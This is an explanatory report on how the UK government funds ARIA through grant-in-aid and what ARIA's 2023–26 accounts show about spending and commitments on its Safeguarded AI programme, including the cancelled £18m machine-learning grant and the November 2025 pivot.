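# UK government grant-in-aid to ARIA and what its accounts show about spending on Safeguarded AI

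## What is ARIA, and what do its annual accounts report?

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a UK public body that funds high-risk scientific research. One of its programmes is Safeguarded AI, a £59m effort to provide mathematical assurance about what AI systems will do. ARIA receives public money through the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and accounts for it each year in a report to Parliament.

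The ARIA Act received Royal Assent in February 2022, and the agency was legally established on 25 January 2023. Its initial allocation was about £800m over the five years to 2025–26, according to ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2023-24* (2024). ARIA started later than the government had planned, which delayed its research, so the £800m is a poor guide to what it had spent by any given date. Ministers cannot dissolve the agency until ten years after the Act passed.

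ARIA is a non-departmental public body. It has its own board and makes its own decisions, while a sponsoring department funds it and answers to Parliament for that funding. Its first sponsor was the old business department, but the government broke that up within weeks of ARIA's creation and ARIA passed to DSIT. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported DSIT's merger with the business and trade department on 21 July 2026, and the Royal Society's *Changes to government science department* gives the successor's name as the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. All the accounts ARIA has published so far predate the merger and name DSIT as the funder.

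Like DARPA, the US defence research agency that inspired it, ARIA puts individual Programme Directors in charge of research. They usually serve three years, with a possible two-year extension (ARIA, *Term-limited by design*, 2026). A director first defines an "opportunity space", a research area that ARIA considers important and neglected. The director then designs a programme within that space, which is a set of funded projects with one budget. The first eight directors arrived in October 2023 and defined seven opportunity spaces between them.

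The Act allows ARIA to give "particular weight" to the potential benefits of research that "carries a high risk of failure", and its chair, Matt Clifford, wrote in the first annual report that "only a fraction of our programmes will succeed". Directors can stop projects and move the money at short notice, so a cancelled project or an underspent budget is not, on its own, a sign that something went wrong. ARIA accepts a high risk of failure only in the science, and sets itself a low tolerance of risk for fraud, financial control and compliance with the law.

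### Safeguarded AI

David "davidad" Dalrymple, a software engineer who had been a research fellow in AI safety at Oxford, was one of ARIA's founding directors in October 2023 and designed Safeguarded AI. The programme aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check other AI systems before people relied on them. The gatekeeper would use a scientific world model, which is a mathematical description of the setting in which the other system acts, such as an electricity grid. It would then prove that the system's behaviour stayed within safe limits in that model. In August 2024 ARIA (2024) was seeking teams to show that a gatekeeper could improve both the performance and the reliability of current operations in safety-critical fields. In November 2025 ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced a shift away from specialised AI systems and towards the mathematical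 tools themselves. Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme from the start, now directs it, and ARIA described the handover as recent on 30 April 2026. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page lists Dalrymple as Technical Advisor.

### How the money reaches a research team

DSIT funds ARIA through grant-in-aid, which is cash that a department gives a public body for its work in general rather than for a particular project. The rules are in DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), which DSIT and ARIA agreed and the Treasury approved.

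Each year DSIT asks Parliament for funds, including ARIA's grant-in-aid, in a formal request called a Supply Estimate, which the House of Commons votes on. The Estimates also set a yearly limit on ARIA's spending. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) splits this limit into a capital part (CDEL), which covers research and the cost of running the agency, and a resource part (RDEL), which covers only non-cash items such as depreciation.

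DSIT then pays in instalments, and ARIA must apply for each one in writing. ARIA must keep its cash balance as low as efficient operation allows, and any grant-in-aid it has not drawn by the end of the financial year lapses. If DSIT holds back a payment so that ARIA does not end the year with too much cash, it can provide the money for outstanding bills the following year, subject to Parliament's approval. Because grant-in-aid follows ARIA's bills, it can stay small long after ARIA has announced large programmes.

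DSIT agreed that ARIA's programme portfolio would be "set by ARIA, not ministers", and that people with relevant technical expertise would choose the projects. The Treasury cleared a single business case for the whole agency, covering the funding settlement that followed the 2020 Spending Review. ARIA did not need to clear another with DSIT or the Treasury during that settlement, so Safeguarded AI did not need its own. ARIA does need permission for spending outside its delegated powers or its annual budget, and for anything "novel, contentious or repercussive". Under the agreement, however, novel or contentious research does not count as novel or contentious spending.

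The research team is paid last, after it has done the work and submitted a claim for its costs. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–25* (2025) describes these payments as made in arrears and dependent on the team's performance.

DSIT may be legally able to earmark part of its grant-in-aid for Safeguarded AI. The Act lets the Secretary of State attach conditions to grants to ARIA, and the framework agreement's summary of the Act mentions no limit on what the conditions may cover. But reserving money for one programme would be hard to reconcile with DSIT's undertaking to leave the portfolio to ARIA. The agreement creates no legal powers or duties, but both sides have agreed to work within it. The accounts show no earmarking either. They record each year's grant-in-aid as one sum, credited to ARIA's general reserve.

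Some doubt remains because DSIT also sends ARIA delegation and allocation letters, which could in principle contain a condition. The framework agreement may also be out of date. It was due for review by January 2026, but the government web page that carries it, DSIT's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency framework agreement* (2023), gives April 2023 as the last update. Still, the evidence suggests that DSIT funds ARIA and that ARIA chose to fund Safeguarded AI. Ministers' influence is mostly indirect. The Secretary of State appoints the chair and most of the other non-executive board members, and the Government Chief Scientific Adviser has a seat on the board. The Secretary of State can also direct what ARIA's accounts must contain and how ARIA prepares them, but can direct how the agency carries out its functions only on national security grounds.

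### One grant, four years

"What ARIA spent" on a programme could mean any of four amounts. The programme budget is the sum that ARIA approves or announces before it signs any contracts. A commitment is the part of a signed funding agreement that has not yet become expenditure. Expenditure is the cost that ARIA records when a team does the work, whether or not ARIA has paid for it. The fourth amount is the cash that ARIA has paid.

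Suppose, for example, that in February 2024 ARIA sets aside £100,000 of a programme's budget for a study of proof-checking software. It signs an agreement with a university team in November 2024. The team does all the work between January and March 2026, and ARIA pays the claim in May 2026. Because UK government financial years end on 31 March, these four events fall in four different financial years.

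| Financial year | Event | Where the £100,000 appears |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | ARIA approves the budget | In the programme budget, but nowhere in the financial statements |
| 2024–25 | ARIA signs the agreement | As a commitment at 31 March 2025 |
| 2025–26 | The team does the work | As expenditure for the year, and as an unpaid bill at 31 March 2026 |
| 2026–27 | ARIA pays the claim | As cash going out, with no new expenditure |

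DSIT would not need to supply the cash until 2026–27 either, a year after the expenditure. In practice, most teams work across several financial years, so at any year-end a single grant is usually part expenditure and part commitment.

The expenditure figure is also partly an estimate, because at the end of March ARIA has to value work that teams have done but not yet billed. In the 2024–25 accounts, ARIA based that value on verified claims from the teams. A year later, with many more projects running, it also used quarterly reports and a model that predicts progress from past projects. ARIA says that valuing this unbilled work is the judgement that most affects its accounts.

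### The three reports

ARIA has published three annual reports. Each has an HC number, which means the House of Commons ordered it to be printed.

| Report | Period | Auditor's signature | House of Commons printing order |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC 31 | 25 January 2023 to 31 March 2024 | 11 July 2024 | 24 July 2024 |
| HC 1021 | 1 April 2024 to 31 March 2025 | 9 July 2025 | 10 July 2025 |
| HC 429 | 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 15 July 2026 |

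HC 31 covers ARIA's first accounting period, which lasted a little over 14 months because the Act set it to end on the second 31 March after ARIA's creation. (HC 1021 rounds this up to 15 months.) HC 31 describes an agency still hiring staff and choosing its first research areas. ARIA awarded no grants in that period, and research spending first appears in HC 1021.

All three reports contain a performance report, which describes what ARIA did and how its spending compared with its limit; an accountability report, which covers governance, risk and pay; and financial statements with notes. From HC 1021 onwards, one of the notes breaks down research expenditure by opportunity space. This expenditure includes ARIA's grants and contracts with outside teams and other direct research costs, such as workshops, but excludes general running costs.

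The note does not give figures for individual programmes, projects or recipients, so it has no line for Safeguarded AI. The relevant line is Mathematics for Safe AI, the opportunity space in which HC 1021 places the programme. For later years the right line is less clear, because ARIA's website now lists Safeguarded AI under a different space, Trust Everything, Everywhere, and HC 429 has separate lines for the two spaces.

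ARIA's accounts matter more than those of most public bodies because ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so people outside government cannot use the Act to make it release a programme's ledger. DSIT is not exempt and may disclose what it holds about ARIA. ARIA has also agreed to publish the regional distribution of its programme funding and the names of recipients, except any that are sensitive for national security.

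### What the auditor checked

The Comptroller and Auditor General, Gareth Davies, audits ARIA's accounts under the ARIA Act. Davies heads the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament and is independent of the government.

Each year Davies gives two main opinions. The first is on whether the financial statements give a "true and fair view" of ARIA's position and its expenditure for the year. The second is on regularity, which means whether ARIA used the money for the purposes Parliament intended and whether its transactions were within its powers. A grant that ARIA had no authority to make would fail the regularity test even if it were recorded correctly. Davies gave clean opinions on both in all three years and added each time that he had "no observations to make". The only losses ARIA has had to report are £20,492 of "fruitless payments" in 2025–26, which are,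 roughly, money it paid without getting any benefit.

The audit opinions cover the financial statements and their notes, including the figure for Mathematics for Safe AI and the commitments. They do not cover most of the performance report. Davies checks whether that report is consistent with the statements and with what he learned during the audit, but gives no other assurance about it. The £471m that ARIA gives as the total for its first seven programmes receives only this limited check, because a programme budget is not yet a transaction.

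The auditor looks for errors in the financial statements that are large enough to influence someone relying on the accounts, so they might well miss a small cost that ARIA had booked to the wrong opportunity space.

ARIA could get a clean audit opinion even if the research it funded was not worth funding, as long as it recorded the spending accurately and stayed within its powers. ARIA's chief executive is responsible for value for money. Kathleen Fisher took over that post from Ilan Gur in February 2026. The Comptroller and Auditor General can examine value for money separately, with access to the papers of the teams that ARIA funds, and DSIT has scheduled a formal review of the agency for 2032.

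## How much did DSIT pay ARIA, and how much did ARIA spend?

By 31 March 2026 DSIT had paid ARIA £178.4m in grant-in-aid, and ARIA had recorded £191.6m of expenditure. More than three-quarters of each total came in the last of the three accounting periods. The figures for that year come from ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026), and the earlier figures come from its two previous reports.

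| £m | 25 January 2023 to 31 March 2024 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grant-in-aid from DSIT** | 9.375 | 31.500 | 137.532 | 178.407 |
| Staff | 4.138 | 6.435 | 10.354 | 20.927 |
| Other operating costs | 4.408 | 7.716 | 13.308 | 25.432 |
| Research | 0 | 16.517 | 128.471 | 144.988 |
| Depreciation and other small items | 0.030 | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.214 |
| **Total expenditure** | 8.576 | 30.725 | 152.260 | 191.561 |
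| Research as a share of expenditure | 0% | 54% | 84% | 76% |

### The cost of setting up and running ARIA

Almost everything ARIA spent in its first period went on setting up the agency. It took over no assets from the old business department and had to hire a whole team, which reached 37 people by March 2024. It opened its first funding call for a full programme that month, just before the period ended.

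ARIA spent just under half of the £8.6m on staff. Of the rest, it spent £1.0m on communications and events, £0.8m on IT, £0.6m on recruitment, training and other personnel costs, £0.6m on rent and buildings, and £0.5m on lawyers and other professional advisers. Another £0.6m went to outside specialists who helped the Programme Directors design their funding calls and prepare to award grants, so ARIA was already paying for preparatory work on its programmes even though its accounts show no research spending.

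ARIA still records that kind of support as an operating cost, and it came to £2.3m in 2025–26. A programme such as Safeguarded AI therefore costs somewhat more to run than the research figures show. The accounts do not break the £2.3m down by programme.

Between 2024–25 and 2025–26, ARIA's staff and other operating costs together rose by about two-thirds, from £14.2m to £23.7m, while its research spending rose nearly eightfold. ARIA had 86 staff by March 2026. More than half of the staff bill, £5.7m, went on people without permanent contracts, including fixed-term employees, agency workers and secondees. Rent and buildings had become the largest non-staff operating cost, at £3.1m, whereas in its first period ARIA had used hot desks in the British Library.

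### Why grant-in-aid, expenditure and cash differ

ARIA records grant-in-aid when the cash arrives, but records research costs when the teams do the work. The difference between the two amounts was small in 2024–25 and large in 2025–26. The table below reconciles that difference with the change in ARIA's bank balance.

| £m | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant-in-aid minus expenditure | +0.775 | −14.728 |
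| Increase in unpaid bills | +9.701 | +24.656 |
| Increase in advance payments and deposits | −1.750 | −7.115 |
| Equipment purchases, less depreciation and disposals | −0.089 | −0.117 |
| **Change in cash** | **+8.637** | **+2.696** |
| Cash at 31 March | 10.363 | 13.059 |

In 2024–25 DSIT paid ARIA only £0.775m more than ARIA's expenditure, yet ARIA's cash rose by £8.637m, mainly because ARIA had not yet paid for some of the research that teams had done. At 31 March 2025 ARIA put these unpaid grant costs at £8.924m, up from nothing a year earlier. It had already counted them as expenditure but still held the cash. ARIA had paid out at most £7.6m of the £16.5m it recorded for research that year.

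The £10.4m bank balance was not spare money, because ARIA owed £10.9m in total.

In 2025–26 grant-in-aid fell £14.7m short of expenditure. ARIA started the year with £1.574m more in assets than in debts and ended it with net liabilities of £13.154m. At the end of the year it had £22.4m in assets and owed £35.5m, including an estimated £28.7m for research costs it had recorded but not yet paid. ARIA's expenditure since 2023 exceeds the grant-in-aid it has received by the same £13.154m.

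ARIA's net liabilities are mostly a matter of timing, although net liabilities on this scale might be a warning sign in a company. Grant-in-aid arrives after ARIA's bills, so a year in which research grows quickly will tend to end with liabilities greater than assets. DSIT had already allocated ARIA's grant-in-aid for 2026–27 when ARIA signed the accounts.

ARIA owed £35.5m and had £13.1m in the bank, so it needed about £22.5m more to pay its debts. This cash shortfall was larger than its net liabilities because about £9.0m of its assets were advance payments and deposits, which cannot be used to settle bills. (ARIA pays research teams in advance in a small number of cases.) Grant-in-aid for 2026–27 will presumably cover most of the shortfall, so part of that grant will pay for work already included in 2025–26 expenditure.

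ARIA's reserves were positive in its first two balance sheets and negative in the third, but all three print that year's figure in brackets, which accountants usually use for negative numbers. The first two reports give reserves of (799) and (1,574), in thousands of pounds. The third reprints the second of these, for 2025, without brackets and gives the 2026 figure as (13,154).

### Spending against the yearly limit

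ARIA called its yearly limit a "financial target" in the first two reports and an "authorised spending limit" in the third. It reported January to March 2023 separately from the following financial year.

| Period | Limit or target (£m) | Expenditure (£m) | Difference (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January to 31 March 2023 | 3.000 | 0.641 | 2.359 under |
| 2023–24 | 7.530 | 7.935 | 0.405 over |
| 2024–25 | 27.585 | 30.725 | 3.140 over |
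| 2025–26 | 183.951 | 152.260 | 31.691 under |

Nearly all of each limit is capital, although ARIA's own equipment was worth £0.3m in March 2026. DSIT's *Accountability report* (2025) explains that government budgets treat research and development as capital spending, even though the accounts treat it as an ordinary cost of the year.

Over the first two rows combined, ARIA spent about £2.0m less than it could have. It attributed this largely to its late start, which fits the figures, since the whole underspend arose in the first nine weeks.

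ARIA then went over its target two years running. It was supposed to keep as close to the target as possible, but in 2024–25 it overspent by 11%, which the financial review in that year's report does not explain. The overspend was minor for the government because Parliament's legal limits apply to DSIT's budget as a whole, and DSIT finished the year £110m below its capital limit.

The 2025–26 underspend was ten times as large, at 17% of the limit. ARIA says that it "does not seek to maximise expenditure" against the limit because it moves money during the year as projects succeed or fail, which it regards as a way of getting value for money. This argument has some merit, since an agency that had to spend its full budget every March would have a reason to keep funding weak projects.

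It is probably not the whole explanation, however. ARIA began the year with signed agreements for about £111m of research due within twelve months, and its running costs came to about £24m. To reach the limit, it would have had to spend roughly £49m more on research under agreements it had not yet signed. Its second group of Programme Directors had joined only in April 2025, and ARIA did not expect their programmes to start spending until 2026. The seven opportunity spaces they opened cost less than £1m in total in 2025–26. So at least some of the underspend seems to be due to the time new programmes take to start, rather than to decisions to stop or shrink old ones. ARIA does not say how much was due to each.

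ARIA expected the underspend. In January 2026 it forecast expenditure of about £150m, plus or minus £15m, and actual expenditure was within about £2m of that forecast.

ARIA acknowledges in its statement on risk that spending much more or less than planned can have "knock-on effects" on funding elsewhere in the department and the Treasury. If ARIA doesn't spend money set aside for it, another research body could have used that money. ARIA classes this as a medium risk and accepts it as a consequence of the freedom it gives directors.

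### Do DSIT's own figures agree?

They agree on ARIA's expenditure and on its limit, but DSIT's main published tables do not show ARIA's grant-in-aid separately.

An annex to DSIT's annual report for 2024–25 puts ARIA's operating expenditure at £31m, which matches the £30.7m in ARIA's own accounts. DSIT warns that the annex will not exactly match the accounts of the bodies it funds. For example, the annex and ARIA's accounts both show total staff costs of about £6m, but they divide this differently between permanent and other staff.

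The limit for 2025–26 also matches. DSIT's Main Estimate, its budget request at the start of the year, went to Parliament on 15 May 2025 (DSIT, 2025). In the accompanying memorandum, DSIT gave ARIA a capital budget of £183.7m out of a departmental total of £14.7bn. DSIT later cut the departmental total by about £183m in a Supplementary Estimate but left ARIA's share at £183.7m. ARIA's £31.7m underspend is therefore measured against the original limit, which DSIT had not lowered to match ARIA's slower spending.

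Grant-in-aid is harder to check from outside. DSIT reported paying £9,752.6m in cash to all its arm's-length bodies in 2024–25. ARIA's £31.5m would be about 0.3% of that, too little to check against the total. The evidence for the yearly payments therefore comes mainly from ARIA's own accounts. It is still good evidence, because the payments reconcile with ARIA's expenditure, debts and bank balance in every period, and the Comptroller and Auditor General audits both ARIA and DSIT.

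For 2025–26, DSIT announced an allocation of £184m to ARIA and paid it £137.5m in cash, while ARIA spent £152.3m. Each of these sums could be described as ARIA's funding for the year, but the allocation was about a third higher than the cash paid.

### The original £800m and the 2025 Spending Review

ARIA was initially allocated about £800m over five years, which have now ended. Its total expenditure of £191.6m is 24% of that allocation.

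Only about £30m of the £608m gap comes from ARIA spending less than its yearly limits. The four limits in the table above add up to £222.1m, so spending all of it would have used only 28% of the £800m. The other £578m or so of the gap arose because the limits were far below the original plan, or because ARIA did not yet exist. ARIA had some influence over the limits. It agreed the early targets with DSIT and had to supply spending forecasts, so a slow start would have led to low targets.

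ARIA said in its first report that future spending reviews would look again at its funding, which no longer followed the original business case. (A spending review is the process in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years at a time.)

Under the 2025 Spending Review, ARIA's annual allocation will rise from £184m in 2025–26 to £400m in 2029–30, according to CaSE, which campaigns for UK science and engineering. These are cash figures, so inflation will offset part of the increase. DSIT also gives £184m for 2025–26.

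DSIT reported that its overall capital budget for 2026–27 was £722.9m higher than the previous year's revised budget. The increase came partly from the Spending Review and partly from "Budget Exchanges", which let departments carry some unspent budget into the next year. It is unclear whether the increase includes any of ARIA's unspent £31.7m.

The new allocation starts from ARIA's 2025–26 limit, which was well above what it spent that year. To use the full £400m in 2029–30, ARIA would have to spend more than two and a half times as much as it did in 2025–26.

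## How much was spent on Safeguarded AI and on ARIA's other research?

ARIA's accounts have no separate line for Safeguarded AI. The nearest measure is spending on Mathematics for Safe AI, the opportunity space that includes Safeguarded AI. ARIA spent nothing in that space in 2023–24, £2.323m in 2024–25 and £14.554m in 2025–26, a total of £16.877m.

These figures come from note 4 to the accounts in ARIA's 2024–25 and 2025–26 reports. The table below names the first programme in each of the seven original spaces.

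| £m | First programme | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature Computes Better | Scaling Compute | 6.496 | 23.128 | 29.624 |
| Scoping Our Planet | Forecasting Tipping Points | 1.211 | 17.533 | 18.744 |
| Smarter Robot Bodies | Robot Dexterity | 1.476 | 16.894 | 18.370 |
| Scalable Neural Interfaces | Precision Neurotechnologies | 1.698 | 15.143 | 16.841 |
| **Mathematics for Safe AI** | **Safeguarded AI** | **2.323** | **14.554** | **16.877** |
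| Programmable Plants | Synthetic Plants | 0 | 12.462 | 12.462 |
| Future Proofing Our Climate and Weather | Exploring Climate Cooling | 0 | 8.742 | 8.742 |
| Activation Partners | | 3.286 | 17.669 | 20.955 |
| Seven newer spaces | | 0 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| AI Scientist and other | | 0.027 | 1.551 | 1.578 |
| **All research** | | **16.517** | **128.471** | **144.988** |

Activation Partners are organisations that ARIA pays to help turn research into companies and products. ARIA spent more on them than on Mathematics for Safe AI in both years. They work across ARIA's opportunity spaces, so some of that money may have helped AI safety researchers, but note 4 does not break it down. AI Scientist, which has its own line, is a set of 12 nine-month projects testing whether AI systems can plan and run experiments.

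Nature Computes Better was the largest space in both years. Its first programme, Scaling Compute, aims to change how computer hardware processes information. Scaling Compute's awards are much bigger than those for the mathematics in Safeguarded AI. Between July and September 2024, ARIA signed eight Scaling Compute agreements averaging £4.2m each and its first Safeguarded AI agreements, which averaged about £0.25m.

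ARIA recorded no spending in two spaces in 2024–25 because their programmes started late. It signed its first Synthetic Plants agreements on 20 March 2025, eleven days before the financial year ended, and its first Exploring Climate Cooling agreements on 30 May.

Mathematics for Safe AI accounted for 14.1% of ARIA's research spending in 2024–25 and 11.3% in 2025–26. Its share of ARIA's total expenditure rose from 7.6% to 9.6% because research spending grew much faster than running costs. Spending on Mathematics for Safe AI rose more than sixfold, but it fell from second to fifth among the seven original spaces.

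The fall in rank is weak evidence that ARIA had lost interest in the subject. Safeguarded AI was one of the first two programmes to make awards, so it ranked high in a year when most of the others had barely begun. In 2025–26 the second-placed space was only £3.0m ahead of the fifth.

### Why ARIA recorded so little in 2024–25

ARIA took the first applications for Safeguarded AI from 11 April to 28 May 2024, but it did not sign an agreement until 13 August, more than a third of the way through the financial year.

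ARIA publishes a quarterly list of its agreements and payments above £25,000. The *Procurement Pipeline* (2024) for July to September has 22 entries for Safeguarded AI, worth about £5.3m, although one looks like a duplicate. Nearly all of these agreements ran for twelve months, so only a little over half of the work could fall before the financial year closed at the end of March. The *Procurement Pipeline* (2024) for October to December adds three more entries. The *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) for January to March adds another eleven, worth £5.1m, but those teams had less than eleven weeks before the year ended.

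If every team had started on the day of its agreement and worked at an even pace, the programme would have cost about £3.6m by 31 March 2025. ARIA recorded spending of about two-thirds of that amount for the whole opportunity space. The accounts do not explain the difference, but the most likely reason is that research teams take time to hire people and start work.

Payment in arrears also affects the figures, but mainly the cash paid rather than the spending recorded. For example, the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification, a company working on the programme's mathematical theory, signed a twelve-month agreement for £334,686 on 28 August 2024. ARIA's lists show three payments to it by the end of March, totalling £83,791. That is a quarter of the agreed sum, although seven of the twelve months had passed. (ARIA may also have made payments too small to appear on the lists.) The £2.323m should include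 the work the company had done by then, whether or not ARIA had paid for it.

Spending rose in 2025–26 largely because more teams worked for more of the year. Most of the first teams continued into late summer, and most of those that signed in early 2025 had agreements lasting the whole year. ARIA signed nine more Safeguarded AI agreements, worth £14.8m in total, between July and September 2025, according to its *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) for that quarter. Seven were worth more than £750,000 each.

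### How much of the line is seed projects?

Programme Directors can also fund seed projects, which are small awards in the same opportunity space but outside the main programme. Note 4 combines spending on seeds and programmes. In 2024–25, for example, ARIA recorded spending in five spaces but had only three programmes under way by the end of the year. In Scoping Our Planet, it signed eleven seed agreements worth £5.2m between August and December 2024, but signed almost all the agreements for the Forecasting Tipping Points programme after mid-February 2025, so most of the £1.2m recorded for that space was probably for seeds.

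In Mathematics for Safe AI, the seed projects came later. ARIA's call for proposals, *Opportunity Seeds* (2025), opened on 14 January 2025, with decisions due by 7 March. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) for April to June dates the first agreements labelled as seeds in this space to 9 June. The 2024–25 figure of £2.323m is therefore almost certainly all, or nearly all, for Safeguarded AI.

The 2025–26 figure covers more varied work. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* web page lists 15 seed projects, each with a budget of up to £500,000. Several concern formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system does what its designers specified. For instance, researchers at Manchester and Birmingham are working on verifying hardware, and the software company Galois is building a large set of test problems for verifying software. Others are about how AI systems learn. Daniel Murfet of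 the research group Timaeus is applying singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how models such as neural networks learn from data. The forecasting company Metaculus has a project on calculating risks.

Thirteen agreements in ARIA's lists, worth £4.4m in total, are labelled Mathematics for Safe AI. The £497,156 Metaculus agreement is labelled Safeguarded AI, although ARIA's web page counts it as a seed. A £283,061 grant to the University of Edinburgh, also labelled Safeguarded AI, is probably the fifteenth seed, since Edinburgh leads the only seed project without another obvious match. Together the fifteen would come to about £5.2m, close to the £5m ARIA had planned. The inconsistent labels make it harder to separate the seeds from the programme, but they should not affect the total in note 4, because both belong to the same space.

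The seed teams had probably not spent all of that money by 31 March 2026, since several had agreements running into 2027 or later. If we again assume that every team started on signing and worked at an even pace, the fifteen projects would have cost about £3.4m by then. If they started as slowly as the first Safeguarded AI teams seem to have done, they would have cost nearer £2m. Subtracting these estimates from the £16.9m recorded for the space would leave roughly £13m to £15m of direct spending on Safeguarded AI over the two years. Even if the seed teams had spent the full value of their agreements, about £11.7m would be left for the programme.

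Whether to subtract the seeds depends on the purpose. They should be subtracted for any comparison with the programme's £59m budget, because ARIA describes them as outside the scope of programmes. It makes more sense to include them when measuring what ARIA spends on mathematical approaches to AI safety. In its call for seeds, ARIA excluded ideas within Safeguarded AI's scope but invited small prototypes of the programme's methods, teaching materials based on its research, and criticism of its assumptions. Vanessa Kosoy, Sam Staton and Mirco Giacobbe each appear on both ARIA's list of Safeguarded AI projects and its list of seeds.

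ARIA's website in one place lists Safeguarded AI under Trust Everything, Everywhere, which creates a smaller uncertainty. ARIA recorded only £0.322m for that space in 2025–26, so even adding all of it to Safeguarded AI would hardly change the programme's total. At least some of it was probably for other work, because ARIA had planned about ten small preparatory projects there, with a budget of £200,000.

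### Staff and running costs

Note 4 leaves out rent, IT and other general costs, and the cost of ARIA's staff, including the technical specialists who help Programme Directors to assess and manage projects. It is unclear how workshops are classified, because ARIA includes their costs in its definition of research spending but also counts hosting "programmatic workshops" under communications and engagement, which is a running cost.

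The accounts do not divide running costs among programmes, but a rough estimate is possible. In 2024–25 ARIA spent £14.208m on everything other than research. Dividing that in proportion to research spending would add about £2.0m to Mathematics for Safe AI, taking it from £2.3m to £4.3m. Dividing it equally among the seven original spaces gives almost the same result. The proportional method would add about £2.7m in 2025–26, for a total of £17.2m.

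This is an illustration, not an accounting figure. Much of the £14.2m went on things ARIA would have needed anyway, such as an office and a finance team, so cancelling Safeguarded AI would not have saved £2.0m. Including running costs in this way would nearly double the 2024–25 figure but add less than a fifth to the 2025–26 one.

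## How much has ARIA committed to Safeguarded AI, and how firm is the money?

By the end of June 2026, ARIA had signed agreements for roughly £39m of the £59m it announced for Safeguarded AI, going by its published lists. It can stop future payments under those agreements with 60 days' notice. The other £20m or so was budgeted but not covered by signed agreements, so ARIA could redirect it without breaking any contract.

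### ARIA's agreements as a whole

By 31 March 2025 ARIA had approved seven programmes with budgets totalling £471m, according to ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2024–25* (2025). It had signed programme agreements for £219m, a little under half that amount. It had also signed agreements for £15m for 27 seed projects and £61m for Activation Partners, which brought the total for signed agreements to £295m.

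| £m | 31 March 2025 | 31 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Research agreements** | 295.0 | 514.1 |
| **Still to be spent** | 278.1 | 370.4 |
| Due within one year | 111.3 | 202.9 |
| Due in one to five years | 166.9 | 167.5 |

ARIA uses "committed" for both of the main rows. Its chief executive wrote in the latest report that ARIA had "committed over £500m", which is the full value of the agreements. Note 9 to the accounts counts only the £370.4m.

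Neither sum is fully binding because, according to Note 9, the agreements contain a 60-day break clause that lets ARIA end future payments by giving notice. Under government accounting rules the agreements therefore do not count as "non-cancellable", and ARIA discloses them only because the amounts are so large. The only contract it lists as non-cancellable is for office space, with £2.6m left to pay.

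If ARIA had given notice on every research agreement on 1 April 2026, it would have owed the teams about £33m on top of its existing bills, assuming they kept working at an even pace for 60 days and ARIA paid for that work. It could have avoided the other £337m. ARIA is very unlikely to end all its agreements at once, but the clause also lets it end those in any single programme.

Note 9 does not break down the commitments by programme, so the amount for Safeguarded AI has to be worked out from ARIA's funding calls and its quarterly lists of agreements.

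### Where the £59m was meant to go

ARIA divided Safeguarded AI into technical areas (TAs), each with its own funding calls.

- **TA1.1, theory.** Mathematicians would define languages in which people, and later AI systems, could write world models, safety requirements and proofs. ARIA offered up to £3.5m for the first year.
- **TA1.2 and TA1.3, tools.** Software teams would turn the theory into working programs (TA1.2) and design ways for people to use them (TA1.3).
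- **TA1.4, social questions.** Researchers in economics, law and politics would study how to govern the technology in the public interest.
- **TA2, machine learning.** A single non-profit organisation would receive £18m to develop AI that could use the tools.
- **TA3, applications.** Teams would try the approach in fields such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. ARIA set aside £5.4m for a first phase and £8.4m for a second.

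The sums for TA1.1, TA2 and TA3 add up to £35.3m. That left about £24m for the tools, the social research, any later years of theory and anything else.

ARIA's quarterly lists label an agreement "Safeguarded AI" without giving its technical area, but the dates and recipients usually make the area fairly clear. For example, Find a Tender (2024), the government's procurement website, gave 2 October 2024 as the deadline for one Safeguarded AI call. Between December and February, ARIA signed nine agreements, mostly for 15 months, with recipients including a clinical trials company and a telecommunications company. These are almost certainly the first phase of TA3. Find a Tender gave 2 January 2025 as the deadline for another call, and from late March ARIA signed with organisations such as the AI & Democracy Foundation and the Institute for Law & AI, which fits TA1.4.

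| Technical area | ARIA's planned funding | Likely agreements | Value when signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1.1 theory | Up to £3.5m in first year | 22 | £5.5m |
| TA1.2 and TA1.3 tools | Part of the remaining £24m | 8 | £15.1m |
| TA1.4 social questions | Part of the remaining £24m | 6 | £3.1m |
| TA2 main grant | £18m | 0 | £0 |
| TA3 first phase | £5.4m | 9 | £4.8m |
| TA3 second phase | £8.4m | 0 | £0 |

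The theory agreements totalled about £2m more than the call had offered for the first year, although one of them ran for two years. ARIA seems to treat the sums in its calls as plans it can exceed or cut.

### The pivot of November 2025

ARIA cancelled the £18m grant in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In an interview ARIA published on 28 November, Dalrymple, then still Programme Director, said every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, had also exceeded expectations. Dalrymple now thought commercial developers would soon produce many of the abilities the grant was meant to fund.

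The decision was quick. Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably not select a winner. Ant Rowstron, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked whether they could simply stop, and Ilan Gur, then chief executive, agreed during a call.

The reasoning seems sound on capabilities, since there is little point in spending £18m of public money on something that much richer companies are about to build. But ARIA had also required the winning organisation to meet high standards of governance and security, and it gives up that control if it relies on commercial models.

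ARIA's new plan partly deals with this problem. A small, trusted program would check each proof, so users would not need to trust the AI that wrote it. They would still need to trust the people or systems that defined "safe", because a proof can only show that software meets its stated requirements.

In 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of TA3. The original aim was to show that developers could offer powerful AI through a restricted service with safety guarantees, instead of a general-purpose chatbot. That would reduce the risk only if dangerous models were not openly available, and ARIA concluded that this assumption had proved false. It let the first-phase projects run to their planned end and said it might extend a few that had made exceptional progress.

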